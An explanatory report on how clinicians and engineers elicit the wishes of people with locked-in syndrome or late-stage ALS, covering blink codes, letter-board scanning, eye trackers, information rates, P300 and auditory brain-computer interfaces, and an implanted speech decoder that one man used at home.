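# Eliciting the Wishes of Locked-In Patients Through Minimal Communication Channels

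## Locked-in syndrome and the steps from a wish to a message

Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually able only to blink and move the eyes up and down. Its most common cause is a stroke in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. In 1990 a tear in an artery supplying the brainstem put Philippe Vigand, a French publishing executive aged 32, into a coma for two months. When he woke he could not speak, and his doctors took him for a "vegetable". His wife noticed that he blinked in response to her comments and questions, but she had difficulty convincing the doctors. A speech therapist, Philippe Van Eeckhout, confirmed more or less by accident that Vigand was conscious. He was testing Vigand's gag reflex when Vigand bit his finger. Van Eeckhout yelled "chameau" (camel), and Vigand started to grin. Van Eeckhout then asked what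 2 plus 2 was, and Vigand blinked four times. The first phrase Vigand spelled on a letter board was "my feet hurt" (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome*, 2009).

The neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named locked-in syndrome in 1966. Nobody knows how many people have it, and the estimates cited in *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) range from fewer than one to 17 people per million. The French patients' association, ALIS, registered 438 people in its first ten years.

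### What each form leaves

Clinicians classify locked-in syndrome by the voluntary movement that remains. In the classical form, the person can only blink and move the eyes vertically. In the incomplete form, some other voluntary movement survives, perhaps of a finger, a toe or the head. In the complete locked-in state, which many authors call "total" locked-in syndrome, the person has lost all voluntary movement, including that of the eyes. These patients have no way left to show that they are conscious, so other people presume it or try to measure it.

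Schiff writes in the Merck Manual entry *Locked-In Syndrome* (2026) that a typical patient cannot move the lower face or limbs, chew, swallow, speak, breathe, or look from side to side. Hearing, sight and touch remain. When León-Carrión, van Eeckhout and colleagues surveyed 44 members of ALIS for *The locked-in syndrome: a syndrome looking for a therapy* (2002), nearly all the patients reported that they still had their sense of touch. Vigand's feet could hurt for months while he was unable to move them or tell anyone about the pain.

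A patient can move from one form of the syndrome to another. After a brainstem injury, the change is usually towards more movement. Among 95 people in the ALIS database, 92% had regained at least moderate head movement and 65% a small movement in a finger, hand or arm. A patient who can move a single finger may be able to work a switch or a joystick.

### Stroke and ALS

Stroke accounted for 86.4% of the cases in the survey by León-Carrión and colleagues, and head injury for the rest. The damage is usually in the front part of the pons, a section of the brainstem that carries the motor pathways from the brain to the face and body. A stroke there blocks motor commands but can leave the parts of the brain used for thinking intact. The paralysis sets in without warning, within hours or days, and usually doesn't progress after that.

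Tests of thinking mostly support this picture. Gosseries and colleagues report a study of six locked-in patients, three to six years after the injury, whose attention, memory, language and planning did not differ significantly from those of 40 healthy adults. The healthy adults also answered only with their eyes, so the comparison is fair, but six patients are too few to rule out modest deficits. Patients whose injuries extend beyond the brainstem can have cognitive impairments, and Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, describe cognitive function in the syndrome as variable.

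Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) reaches the same place by a slower road. It is a progressive disease of the motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles. Weakness spreads over months and years to the limbs, the throat and the muscles of breathing, while the eyes usually hold out longest. *Clinicopathological characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* sets out a five-stage scale for patients on ventilators:

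- Stage I: communicates in sentences.
- Stage II: gives one-word answers only.
- Stage III: gives only nonverbal yes/no responses.
- Stage IV: sometimes cannot communicate, because the yes/no responses have become uncertain.
- Stage V: cannot communicate by any means.

Seven of the 29 ventilated patients who were autopsied had reached Stage V, and these seven had needed a ventilator significantly earlier than the others.

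Because doctors can predict this course with some accuracy, people with ALS have time to prepare that stroke patients do not. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, they, their carers and their physicians can practise other ways of communicating before they need them. Patients can also say in advance what they would want. But ALS can affect thinking as well as movement, which makes it harder to judge later whether a patient has the capacity to decide. The last stage may not be a locked-in state at all. In *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) examined two patients at the end of the disease and found shrunken brains with low metabolism throughout, a pattern closer to lost consciousness than to locked-in syndrome. They acknowledge that they could not firmly prove the absence of awareness, and two patients are too few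 to show how common the pattern is.

### How people survive for years

Doctors long regarded survival for many years as rare, and death is still the most likely outcome in the acute phase. In older case reviews, 76% of patients with a vascular cause died, and 87% of all deaths came within the first four months. The outlook is much better for patients who survive that period. Gosseries and colleagues, summarising a long follow-up of one American group, give survival rates of 83% at ten years and 40% at twenty years for people who had been medically stable for more than a year. However, the group had only 29 members, and *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome* (2003) reports that 16 of them had died by the follow-up, eleven years after the first study.

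Two treatments make such survival possible. A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs through a mask or a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) when the breathing muscles cannot. A feeding tube, which usually enters the stomach through the wall of the abdomen, delivers food when the patient can no longer swallow safely.

After a stroke, patients differ in how much help they need with breathing and swallowing. Many need a ventilator in the first days or weeks. Schiff counts breathing among the lost functions, while Hordila and colleagues count it among the preserved ones, so evidently some patients come off the ventilator and others don't. Of the four people whom Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues followed up in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (2019), two relied on a stomach tube, one ate puréed food and one ate solid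 food.

Whether most ALS patients live long enough to become locked in depends on ventilation. The disease typically kills within two to three years of onset, when the breathing muscles fail. *Maximizing the Survival of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Patients* cites a Japanese series of 160 patients in which survival was 74 months with tracheostomy ventilation, 48 months with a mask and 32 months with neither. Patients were not randomly assigned to these treatments, so part of the gap may reflect who chooses ventilation. Health systems also differ a great deal in what they offer. Gobert and colleagues give tracheostomy rates of 5% in Europe and 30% in Japan. Ventilation does not stop the nerve cells from degenerating, as *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* stresses, so a patient who accepts it gains years but is also more likely to live long enough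 to lose the use of their eyes.

### Patients whom others take for unconscious

A locked-in patient can look very much like someone who is unaware. People in a coma do not open their eyes and nobody can rouse them. People in a vegetative state (many clinicians now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome") have periods of wakefulness with their eyes open, but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show limited but reproducible signs of awareness and cannot communicate reliably. Locked-in patients are fully aware, but doctors can miss this because they ordinarily judge awareness by movement, for instance by whether a patient pulls away from something painful. Schiff recommends asking every patient who cannot move to blink or to look up and down.

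The survey of ALIS members is still the main source for how long recognition takes. León-Carrión and colleagues found a mean of 78.76 days between the injury and the diagnosis. Gosseries and colleagues, drawing on the same survey, add that the first person to realise that the patient was conscious was a family member in 55% of cases and a physician in 23%, and that several patients waited more than four years. Those long delays are hard to reconcile with the average. Three four-year delays alone would push the mean for 44 people to almost 100 days, so either the average leaves out the longest delays or those patients came from elsewhere. The survey also reached only people who had survived and joined an association, and it necessarily excludes anyone whose consciousness was never noticed. A different study, which Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues cite in *Conscious While Being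 Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (2018), found that relatives were the first to notice in only 33% of cases.

No one knows how often clinicians miss locked-in syndrome. A misdiagnosis rate of about 40% is widely cited, for example in *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome*, but it applies to patients diagnosed as vegetative, and most of those misdiagnosed were found on re-examination to be minimally conscious. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues list twelve reports of misdiagnosis, which include only two individual cases of locked-in syndrome. One is Julia Tavalaro, who woke from a coma in a New York care facility where staff called her "the vegetable". Six years passed before her family saw her try to smile at a dirty joke. The other patient's condition went unrecognized for sixteen years.

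Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues describe an even longer case of their own. A man injured in a car accident in 1992 was diagnosed for twenty years as being in a "coma vigil", an older term for the vegetative state. Six weeks after the accident, a nurse reported that he moved his right hand on command, but his diagnosis did not change. His own family had grown distant. His roommate's family eventually suspected that he was conscious, and his general practitioner sent him to the university hospital in Liège, where examiners tested him seven times in one week. He repeatedly followed simple commands and twice answered questions accurately with a yes/no code. He did best by fixing his gaze on one of two cards placed one above the other. The team revised the diagnosis to incomplete locked-in syndrome. He may have slowly regained awareness at some point in those two decades, when no specialist was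 checking for it.

### From a wish to an action

Once someone has recognised that the patient is conscious, they need a code. They usually start with a yes/no channel, which can carry only one of two answers at a time, such as one blink for yes and two for no, or eyes up for yes and down for no. Each reliable answer can halve the possibilities, so five perfect answers are enough to pick out any letter of the alphabet, since they can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 options. The weakness of a yes/no channel is that the other person has to supply the questions. Vigand could have complained about his feet with a blink only if someone had thought to ask about them.

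When patients can no longer communicate with their muscles, they may be able to use a brain-computer interface, a system that measures brain activity and turns it into text, speech or a command without using any muscle. A camera that follows the gaze across an on-screen keyboard is not a brain-computer interface, because it depends on the eye muscles. Every brain-computer interface contains a decoder, a program that assigns a meaning, such as "yes" or a letter, to a measured signal, much as a nurse does when interpreting a patient's blinks.

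Gobert and colleagues used a sound-based interface of this kind. The patient hears interleaved recordings of a voice repeating "yes" on the right and "no" on the left, and answers a question by attending to one side. Scalp electrodes record the brain's response to each word, which differs slightly depending on whether the patient is attending to it. In a calibration session, the experimenters tell the patient which side to attend to, and the decoder learns from these examples how attention changes that patient's brain responses. For each new question, it then estimates the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the signal. Of 18 healthy volunteers, 17 did better than chance.

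A patient's wish has to pass through seven steps before it has any effect, whether the patient communicates by blinking or through an electrode, and each step can fail.

1. The patient hears and understands the question. One of the two ALS patients in the study by Gobert and colleagues was deaf in the left ear, so the team had to rebuild the sound test for one ear.
2. The patient forms an answer. The other ALS patient followed simple commands at a first examination but not a year later, by which time the brain responses that reflect attention had disappeared as well.
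3. The patient produces a signal. In the early weeks after a brainstem injury, Laureys, Pellas and colleagues note in *The locked-in syndrome: What is it like to be conscious but paralyzed and voiceless?* (2005), eye movements may be inconsistent, very small and easily exhausted.
4. A decoder, human or machine, turns the signal into "yes", "no" or a letter. The interface that worked for 17 of 18 healthy volunteers failed for all three of the patients with brainstem injuries who tried it.
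5. Someone interprets the result as something the patient meant. The wife of a Spanish man whom Hordila and colleagues interviewed saw him make small voluntary movements, and the doctor told her that they were spasms.
6. Someone judges whether the patient has the capacity to make the decision. The man in Liège could not give the date, which an examiner might score as confusion, but he may simply not have seen a calendar for twenty years.
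7. Someone acts on the wish. Gosseries and colleagues retell the case of an 80-year-old woman with locked-in syndrome whose son and physician decided, without her consent, to dull her senses and give supportive care only, and who died shortly afterwards.

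## Communicating by blinks and eye movements

A patient who can still blink or look up can answer questions without equipment, provided they can repeat the movement at will and their partner knows what it means. A speech and language therapist usually identifies a suitable movement. RCSLT's *Guidelines for Speech and Language Therapists working with adults* (2020), written by a group of British therapists, recommend trying yes/no movements and letter boards thoroughly before any high-tech aid. The guidelines concern patients with disorders of consciousness, but a therapist often does not yet know whether a silent, motionless patient has such a disorder or is locked in.

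### Setting up a yes/no code

The therapist first watches the patient at rest, because everyone blinks involuntarily and an involuntary movement cannot count as an answer. RCSLT advises a quiet period of observation at the start of each session, and suggests having a second staff member watch or filming the patient, so that the team can agree on which movements are intended. The therapist then gives a command. Ohio State University's *ICU Communication Screening Protocol* (2011), a one-page bedside form, uses "Blink your eyes twice", since two blinks are less likely to happen by chance than one. The form also has lines for recording how the patient signals yes and no.

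A patient's best movement for communicating may be one outside the eyes. *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* describes an Italian woman, given the pseudonym Lisa, who first showed she was conscious by raising her left eyebrow in answer to questions. A few months later she could also move her left thumb.

Next, everyone has to agree on what the movement means, because there is no standard code. Staff in Cleveland Clinic's *Managing Locked-In Syndrome* asked their patient to blink once for yes and twice for no, while Voity and colleagues use the example of one blink for no and two for yes. A nurse who assumes the wrong code will reverse every answer, so the code should be on a notice by the bed. Even when everyone knows the code, someone who misses the second blink will take the answer to be its opposite. Using two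 different movements avoids this problem. In *Communication board in locked-in syndrome*, a Brazilian patient, her family and the medical team agreed that looking up meant yes and looking down meant no, and then rehearsed the code.

The partner tests the code with control questions, whose answers are already known, such as "Is your name Philippe?" Some of them must have "no" as the right answer, or a patient whose eyes drift upwards would appear to answer every question correctly. The number of correct answers needed to rule out luck can be worked out statistically. The partner can then reverse the code, so that "up" means no, and ask the same questions again. A patient who understands will now look the other way for each answer, which wouldn't happen if their eyes were only drifting.

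*A new procedure for communication with a patient with minimal motor function*, by Uruma, Hashimoto and colleagues, describes a method in which the partner asks every question twice, once in the affirmative and once in the negative. The patient was a 48-year-old man with a brain injury who could move very little and tired severely. To say yes, he moved once for the affirmative version and kept still for the negative one. To say no, he did the opposite. If he responded the same way to both versions, the team took this as a sign of fatigue. With the affirmative question alone, the partner could not have told exhaustion from "no". The method doubles the number of questions, and the negative ones are easy to misunderstand. The team adapted part of a standard language test to check that he understood the procedure.

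Patients need more answers to choose from than yes and no, because they may not know the answer, may find that the question misses the point, or may want to stop. With only two options, they have to give a misleading answer or none. Partners can agree on extra signals in advance, such as a long closure of the eyes for "stop". If the patient has only one movement, the partner can read out a short menu after the question: yes, no, I don't know, ask me something else, stop. *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems* (Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary, 2018) describes a web-based program that guesses a sentence by asking yes/no questions and also accepts "unsure" as an answer. When a user chose "unsure", the program ignored the reply and asked a different question. The users were healthy volunteers, so it is still unclear how well the option would work for a patient.

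### Spelling with a partner

Spelling frees the patient from other people's questions, and it needs only one signal. In partner-assisted scanning, a helper offers letters one after another and the patient signals at the right one. Tobii Dynavox's *Communication Board Instructions*, meant for people on ventilators, set out a two-stage version:

1. The partner and the patient agree on a signal for yes, such as looking up.
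2. The partner points to each row of the board in turn, asks whether the letter is there, and pauses.
3. The patient signals at the right row and does nothing at the others.
4. The partner goes through that row letter by letter until the patient signals again.
5. After two letters the partner may guess the word, but has to ask whether the guess is correct.

The best-known user of scanning is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a former editor in chief of the magazine Elle, who had a stroke in December 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Writer’s Spirit Soared With a Blink of His Eye* (1997), he dictated a book, *Le Scaphandre et le Papillon*, by blinking his left eyelid. His speech therapist had rearranged the alphabet so that the most common letters in French came first. FunFactz, a trivia site, gives the order as ESARI NTULO MDPCF BVHGJ QZYXK W.

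The order of the alphabet matters only because some letters are far more common than others. If all 26 were equally common, the helper would read an average of (1 + 26) / 2 = 13.5 letters per selection in any order. For example, to spell "le" in the 24-letter title of Bauby's book, the helper reads 12 letters of an ordinary alphabet to reach L and 5 to reach E, 17 in all. In Bauby's order, the helper reads 9 and 1, or 10 in all. The table gives the totals for the whole title, both with this method and when the helper cuts each alphabet into rows of five and reads out row numbers first.

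| Arrangement | Items read for the title | Items per letter | Signals from the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, single list | 243 | 10.1 | 24 |
| Bauby's order, single list | 172 | 7.2 | 24 |
| Alphabetical, rows of five | 131 | 5.5 | 48 |
| Bauby's order, rows of five | 112 | 4.7 | 48 |

Bauby's order cuts the reading by 29% when the letters are in a single list, though the figure would differ somewhat for another text. Arranging the letters in rows cuts it further, but the patient then has to signal twice for every letter. The single list, though slower, may be better for someone whose eyelid tires quickly.

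FunFactz puts Bauby's speed at about two minutes a word. This is believable because, at 7.2 letters per selection, the helper reads about 36 letters for a five-letter word, or one every 3.3 seconds. The method also depends on helpers who are willing to use it. Most of Bauby's friends used the system, but only two hospital employees did.

It can work much better than this with practised partners. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* (Käthner, Kübler and Halder, 2015) describes a 55-year-old Norwegian man with ALS who had been locked in for six years. He could move his eyes slowly but could not blink at will. His caregivers held up a cardboard frame with groups of letters on it. He looked at a group, the caregiver read out its letters, and he twitched his left eyebrow at the one he wanted. When his eyes were too tired to pick a group, the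 caregiver pointed to the groups one by one instead. People who knew him well could suggest words from the context, which is faster but leaves some doubt about whether the words are his.

### Letting a camera read the eyes

An eye tracker lets a patient type without another person taking part. It shines infrared light at the eyes, and a camera records the reflections. To calibrate it, the patient looks at targets in known positions while the software works out how the reflections correspond to points on the screen. The patient then types on an on-screen keyboard by resting their gaze on a letter for a set period, called the dwell time.

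Dwell time is needed because people use their eyes to look as well as to choose. If every glance counted as a selection, the user could not read the keyboard without typing on it, a problem that designers call the "Midas touch". A longer dwell time reduces this problem but, as Bafna and Hansen note in *SWAET 2018* (2018), limits typing speed. With a dwell time of one second, a five-letter word and a space take at least six seconds, which limits the user to ten words a minute. Even a long dwell time won't prevent accidental selections when the user stares at a key while thinking. The user can delete a stray letter from a message, but if gaze controlled a drug infusion, the mistake might be irreversible.

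People typing by gaze usually write fewer than 10 words a minute, while speech can reach 190, according to Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*. Their program lets the user type only the first letter of each word, and a language model proposes five complete sentences that fit the letters and the conversation so far. For example, it can expand "ishpitb" into "I saw him play in the bedroom". If none of the five is right, the user spells out one or more of the words and the model tries again. Two people with ALS wrote 29–60% faster with this program than with ordinary word prediction. Nineteen people who did not rely on communication aids gained little speed, perhaps because each keystroke took them so little effort.

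More recent systems are still slow without word prediction. *Thrivaad* (2026) describes a program that turns eye signs into letters in English, Hindi and Malayalam. An English letter took 4 to 5 seconds, but "Apple" took 43 seconds, about twice as long as five letters should take at that pace, so much of the time evidently went on something other than forming letters. Word prediction cut the time for "Apple" to 18 seconds and for "Fever" from 44 seconds to 10, or roughly three and six words a minute.

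Other designers have returned to blinks, which require only an ordinary camera and no gaze calibration. In *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities*, Lee and Lee (2025) have the user choose among three groups of letters, then three smaller groups, then three letters. These three choices distinguish 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 options, enough for the English alphabet, and each letter takes three to nine blinks. They offer the method as an alternative to eye trackers, which are expensive and which patients find difficult and frustrating to calibrate.

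*Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a patient learns to use an eye tracker. The patient, a 59-year-old man in China, came to the team four months after a brainstem stroke, able only to blink yes or no. In the first week he practised for ten minutes a day and learned to select his own name. Over the next two months he chose words and icons for simple needs. From the third month he practised more than five times a day and sent short text messages to people outside the hospital. The team did not record his speed or accuracy. He also received a good deal of other therapy, including cognitive and speech training, so his progress cannot be attributed to the tracker alone.

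Some patients who can use a tracker still don't want one. The Norwegian man got every choice right when Käthner and colleagues asked him to look left or right, but setting up the device took about 20 minutes and he preferred his cardboard frame. He had full-time care, and with the frame he was talking to someone directly. A patient who spends hours alone might well decide differently. Käthner and colleagues cite a survey of 30 people with advanced ALS who used eye-tracking computers for an average of 300 minutes a day. Half of them also regularly communicated with a letter board.

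### How much information an answer carries

Speed and accuracy pull against each other, so engineers combine them in one measure, the number of bits in each selection. One bit is what a perfectly reliable yes or no conveys when both answers are equally likely. The usual formula, which Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, recommend as one of two standard measures for comparing brain-computer interfaces, applies equally well to blinks:

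B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options and P is the probability that the channel registers the option the patient meant. The first term is what a perfect channel would carry, and the other two subtract what errors destroy. With two options, log2 N is 1 and N − 1 is 1, so the formula shrinks to B = 1 + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2(1 − P). This gives:

- At 100% accuracy, B = 1 bit.
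- At 90%, B = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.531 bits.
- At 70%, B = 1 − 0.360 − 0.521 = 0.119 bits.

If one yes-or-no answer in ten is wrong, nearly half the information is lost, because the listener cannot tell which answer is wrong. At 70% accuracy, a patient needs more than eight answers to convey as much as one perfect answer, and at 50% the answers convey no information.

Multiplying B by the number of selections per minute gives the information transfer rate. With the eye tracker, the Norwegian man needed 8 seconds for each choice, or 7.5 choices a minute, and made no errors, so the rate was 7.5 bits a minute. Käthner and colleagues also tried electrooculography, in which electrodes beside the eyes pick up the electrical changes that eye movements cause. Each choice between two letters took 12 seconds, or 5 choices a minute, and on the first day the man was right a little over 70% of the time.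 At exactly 70%, the rate is 5 × 0.119, or about 0.6 bits a minute, which is less than a tenth of the eye tracker's rate even though selection was two-thirds as fast.

The formula is exact only when selections are independent, all options are equally likely, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, according to *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*. Conversation rarely meets these conditions. When two users can correct mistakes with a backspace and both produce the same error-free text, the slower one can have the higher bit rate. For a yes/no code, the most serious problem is that a single accuracy figure can hide a difference between the two answers, since a patient might get nearly every "yes" across but lose a third of the "no"s.

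### When the eyes fail

Reflex blinks cause this kind of lopsided error. If one blink means yes, a reflex blink makes a patient who hasn't answered appear to agree. If two blinks mean no, a reflex blink right after a real "yes" makes it look like a "no". A long, deliberate closure is harder to confuse with a reflex blink.

Fatigue affects every method. In the survey of people with advanced ALS, seven of the 30 made little use of their eye trackers, most commonly because of eyestrain or because their eye movements had become too imprecise. Patients can also lose concentration. The Norwegian man, using the electrodes and hearing each set of options twice, made no errors when he spelled two three-letter words chosen by the experimenters. When he tried a word of his own, he gave up after four selections because he could no longer keep track of which sound stood for which letter. *Stage-Based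 Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* (2025) recommends that patients start training on late-stage aids early, since these are tiring and take a long time to learn.

Eye problems can be as limiting as paralysis. Blinking spreads tears, so a patient who seldom blinks can develop dry, sore eyes, which tire sooner and may reflect light poorly to the tracker's camera. A user with double vision sees two overlapping keyboards. Covering one eye can help if the tracker can work from the other. Nystagmus, an involuntary rhythmic movement of the eyes, prevents the steady gaze that dwell selection requires. Lisa's eyes moved up and down constantly and involuntarily, so her team gave her a switch and a device that read the options aloud. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes in lighting or posture can also make a tracker fail.

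Drugs that make a patient drowsy can make a working code appear to fail, and RCSLT tells therapists to consider medication when they schedule an assessment. If a session fails while the patient is sedated, that is a reason to try again later.

Patients with ALS may eventually lose their eye movements too. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* cites a German group of patients who had long-term ventilation withdrawn, 41% of whom had partial or complete paralysis of the eye muscles. The proportion is probably lower among all ventilated ALS patients, because losing the ability to communicate is one reason for withdrawing ventilation.

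Patients lose eye control gradually, and an eye tracker may stop working for them while people can still read their eye movements. One of the two patients whom Gobert and colleagues examined used an eye tracker until the fourth year of his illness. His eye movements then slowed, but his relatives could still recognise them. By March of the fifth year, the movements were too small for a trained neurologist to perceive reliably. The other patient could choose from a list until his sixth year and had a dependable yes/no code until the end of his seventh. The Norwegian man volunteered because he had noticed his eye control declining. He doubted that electrodes would ever detect a movement that his caregivers could not see. Of the three systems he tried, he would consider only the brain-computer interface once his eyes failed.

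## Communicating by brain signals

To use a brain-computer interface, a person has to perform a mental task they can repeat at will, such as waiting for a particular letter or trying to say a word. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the resulting brain activity without surgery, but the signal that reaches them is weak and blurred. Electrodes on or inside the brain record a much clearer signal, at some risk of infection and bleeding.

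### Spelling with the P300

The P300 is a small rise in voltage at the scalp about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare that they have been waiting for. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers* describes the first speller to use it, which Farwell and Donchin built. The user looks at a six-by-six grid of letters and symbols. In each round of 12 flashes, the computer flashes every row and column once in random order, and the user counts the flashes of the letter they want. If that letter is P, in the third row and fourth column, only the flashes of that row and that column should produce a P300. The decoder finds the row and column with the clearest P300 and selects the letter where they cross.

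One round is seldom enough because the P300 is small compared with everything else the electrodes pick up, so the computer repeats the round and averages the responses to each row and column. The P300 remains after averaging because it comes at roughly the same delay each time, while unrelated activity tends to cancel out. Ten repetitions reduce random noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but they take time. *An Intrinsically Explainable Method to Decode P300 Waveforms from EEG Signal Plots* uses data from an experiment with eight ALS patients, in which the computer flashed each row and column ten times for every letter. Each flash and the pause after it lasted a quarter of a second in total, so the 120 flashes took 30 seconds.

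Farwell and Donchin reached an accuracy of 95% at about 26 seconds a character. At that speed, a five-letter word and a space take just over two and a half minutes, which is slower than Bauby's blinking. Patients also make more errors. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of the P3-speller in brain–computer interfaces for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients* found an average accuracy of about 74%, far above the 3% or so expected by chance but well below the 90% that ALS patients say they want. At 74%, the chance of spelling a five-letter word without a mistake is only about 22% (0.74⁵). The studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one patient's accuracy.

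Another drawback of the grid is that the user has to look at it. According to the meta-analysis, ALS patients who have no other means of communication probably cannot make the eye movements that the speller requires. The speller may suit people who are losing other methods but can still direct their gaze. *Attention and P300-based BCI performance in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* cites one person with ALS who used such a system independently at home for a long time and whose quality of life and productivity improved.

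Spellers based on sound do not require the user to look at anything. In *The ASME-speller*, Kojima and Kanoh (2026) assigned a high voice to the top row of a computer keyboard, a middle voice to the middle row and a low voice to the bottom row. The user listens for the letter they want, spoken in the voice of its row. The computer plays each of 30 letters and symbols 15 times, for a total of 450 sounds in 90 seconds. For each sound, the decoder averages the voltage at each of 64 electrodes over each of ten successive tenths of a second. It combines these 640 averages into a score for how closely the brain's response resembles its response to a sound the user is listening for. It then averages the 15 scores for each letter or symbol and selects the one with the highest average.

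Ten healthy people in their twenties got 76% of the letters right this way. Their rate was 2.16 bits a minute, less than a third of what the Norwegian man achieved with an eye tracker. When Kojima and Kanoh reanalysed the recordings and stopped each trial as soon as the evidence was strong enough, the rate more than doubled. They have not yet tested the speller with patients.

### A yes/no interface that most patients could not use

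Good results in healthy volunteers may not carry over to patients. In *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) tested the yes/no interface that Gobert and colleagues used. A voice repeats "yes" in the right ear and "no" in the left. Most of the words last 100 milliseconds, but six in each ear last 150, and the listener answers by counting the longer words on the chosen side. An answer takes 18 seconds for a healthy listener and up to 36 seconds for a patient who needs a slower pace. The healthy volunteers answered 50 easy questions with an average accuracy of 86%.

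Seven patients then tried the interface, three with classical locked-in syndrome and four with ALS. All could still communicate in some other way, so the team could check that they understood the task. To keep it simple, the team told them which side to attend to instead of asking them questions. The decoder identified the correct side in all 30 trials for two of the ALS patients. The other five patients did no better than chance, and two of those with classical locked-in syndrome did not complete calibration.

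The two patients who succeeded had the highest scores for physical function among the four with ALS, though one led the next patient by only one point. One could point a laser at letters by moving the head, and the other could still make sounds that a caregiver understood. The patient with a score of zero, who communicated with eye movements that were already unreliable, did no better than chance.

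A third patient with ALS reached 87% when Séguin and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with fewer electrodes. The figure fell to 63% once they removed the electrical traces of blinks and eye movements, so the decoder may have been relying partly on that patient's eyes. The two successful sessions also had a fault. After the tenth trial, the device began announcing answers unrelated to the patient's brain signals, although the decoder still identified the right side every time. Anyone listening would have thought that the patient had lost control.

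Séguin and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between patients and volunteers. Ventilators and air mattress pumps cause electrical interference, and one patient had a facial spasm that obscured the signal at every electrode. Patients may have cognitive impairments, and ignoring one voice while attending to another for half an hour is demanding. Eye paralysis may also make it harder to direct attention, because the brain systems that plan eye movements overlap with those that direct attention. Three of the five patients who failed showed no sign of normal rapid eye movements in their recordings. If eye paralysis does impair attention, sound-based interfaces of this kind could fail the people they are meant for, who can no longer use their eyes. However, the patients had only one session each, and some people improve with training.

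### From attempted speech to a sentence

An implanted speech interface works with the signals that the brain sends out when a person tries to talk. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man with ALS used at home for nearly two years. UC Davis Health (2026) names him as Casey Harrell. The neurosurgeon David Brandman implanted four small arrays, with 64 electrodes each, in the part of Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. The system turns an attempt to speak into a sentence as follows:

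1. Harrell tries to say something, either with what is left of his voice or by silently moving his face.
2. The electrodes pick up the firing of nearby nerve cells, and a computer summarises the activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, and of silence.
4. A language model, which holds statistics on how words follow one another, searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequences that best fit the sounds. The words appear on a screen as he goes along.
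5. When he stops, a larger language model compares the leading candidates for the whole sentence, and the system settles on one, typically in about two seconds.
6. Harrell can correct the sentence, and he rates how accurate it is. He can then have the computer read it out in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness, or type it into an email.

The system needs the language model because its estimates of the sounds are imperfect and many words sound alike, but the model can also replace what someone meant with something more common. The decoder keeps training on sentences that Harrell confirms as correct, so it can adjust as his brain signals change from day to day.

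Training took little time. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on the same man, the system recognised 99.6% of words from a 50-word vocabulary on the first day, after 30 minutes of training. On the second day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and after another 1.4 hours of training the system's accuracy was 90.2%.

### Casey Harrell's use at home

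Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he had managed 6.8 words a minute through a person who was expert at understanding him, and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. His carers needed about 20 minutes to set up the system each day, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours. He also kept a full-time job. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he explains that he needed a mouse as well as decoded speech to work independently. He controlled the mouse by imagining movements of his right hand, which the same electrodes could detect.

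Card and colleagues report several measures of accuracy that are easy to confuse:

| Setting | How he spoke | Words a minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences from a screen | Aloud | 30.6 | More than 99% of words correct |
| Copying sentences from a screen | Silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words correct |
| His own conversations at home | As he liked, increasingly silently | 56 | 92% of sentences at least mostly correct, by his own rating |

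The researchers could score the copying tests objectively because they knew what Harrell was trying to say. At home only he knew, so he rated the sentences himself. He rated 53.3% as exactly right the first time, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which together make up the 92%. The rest, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. He chose "mostly correct" when at least about two-thirds of the words were right, and a sentence that barely meets that standard can be badly misleading. One of his examples reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

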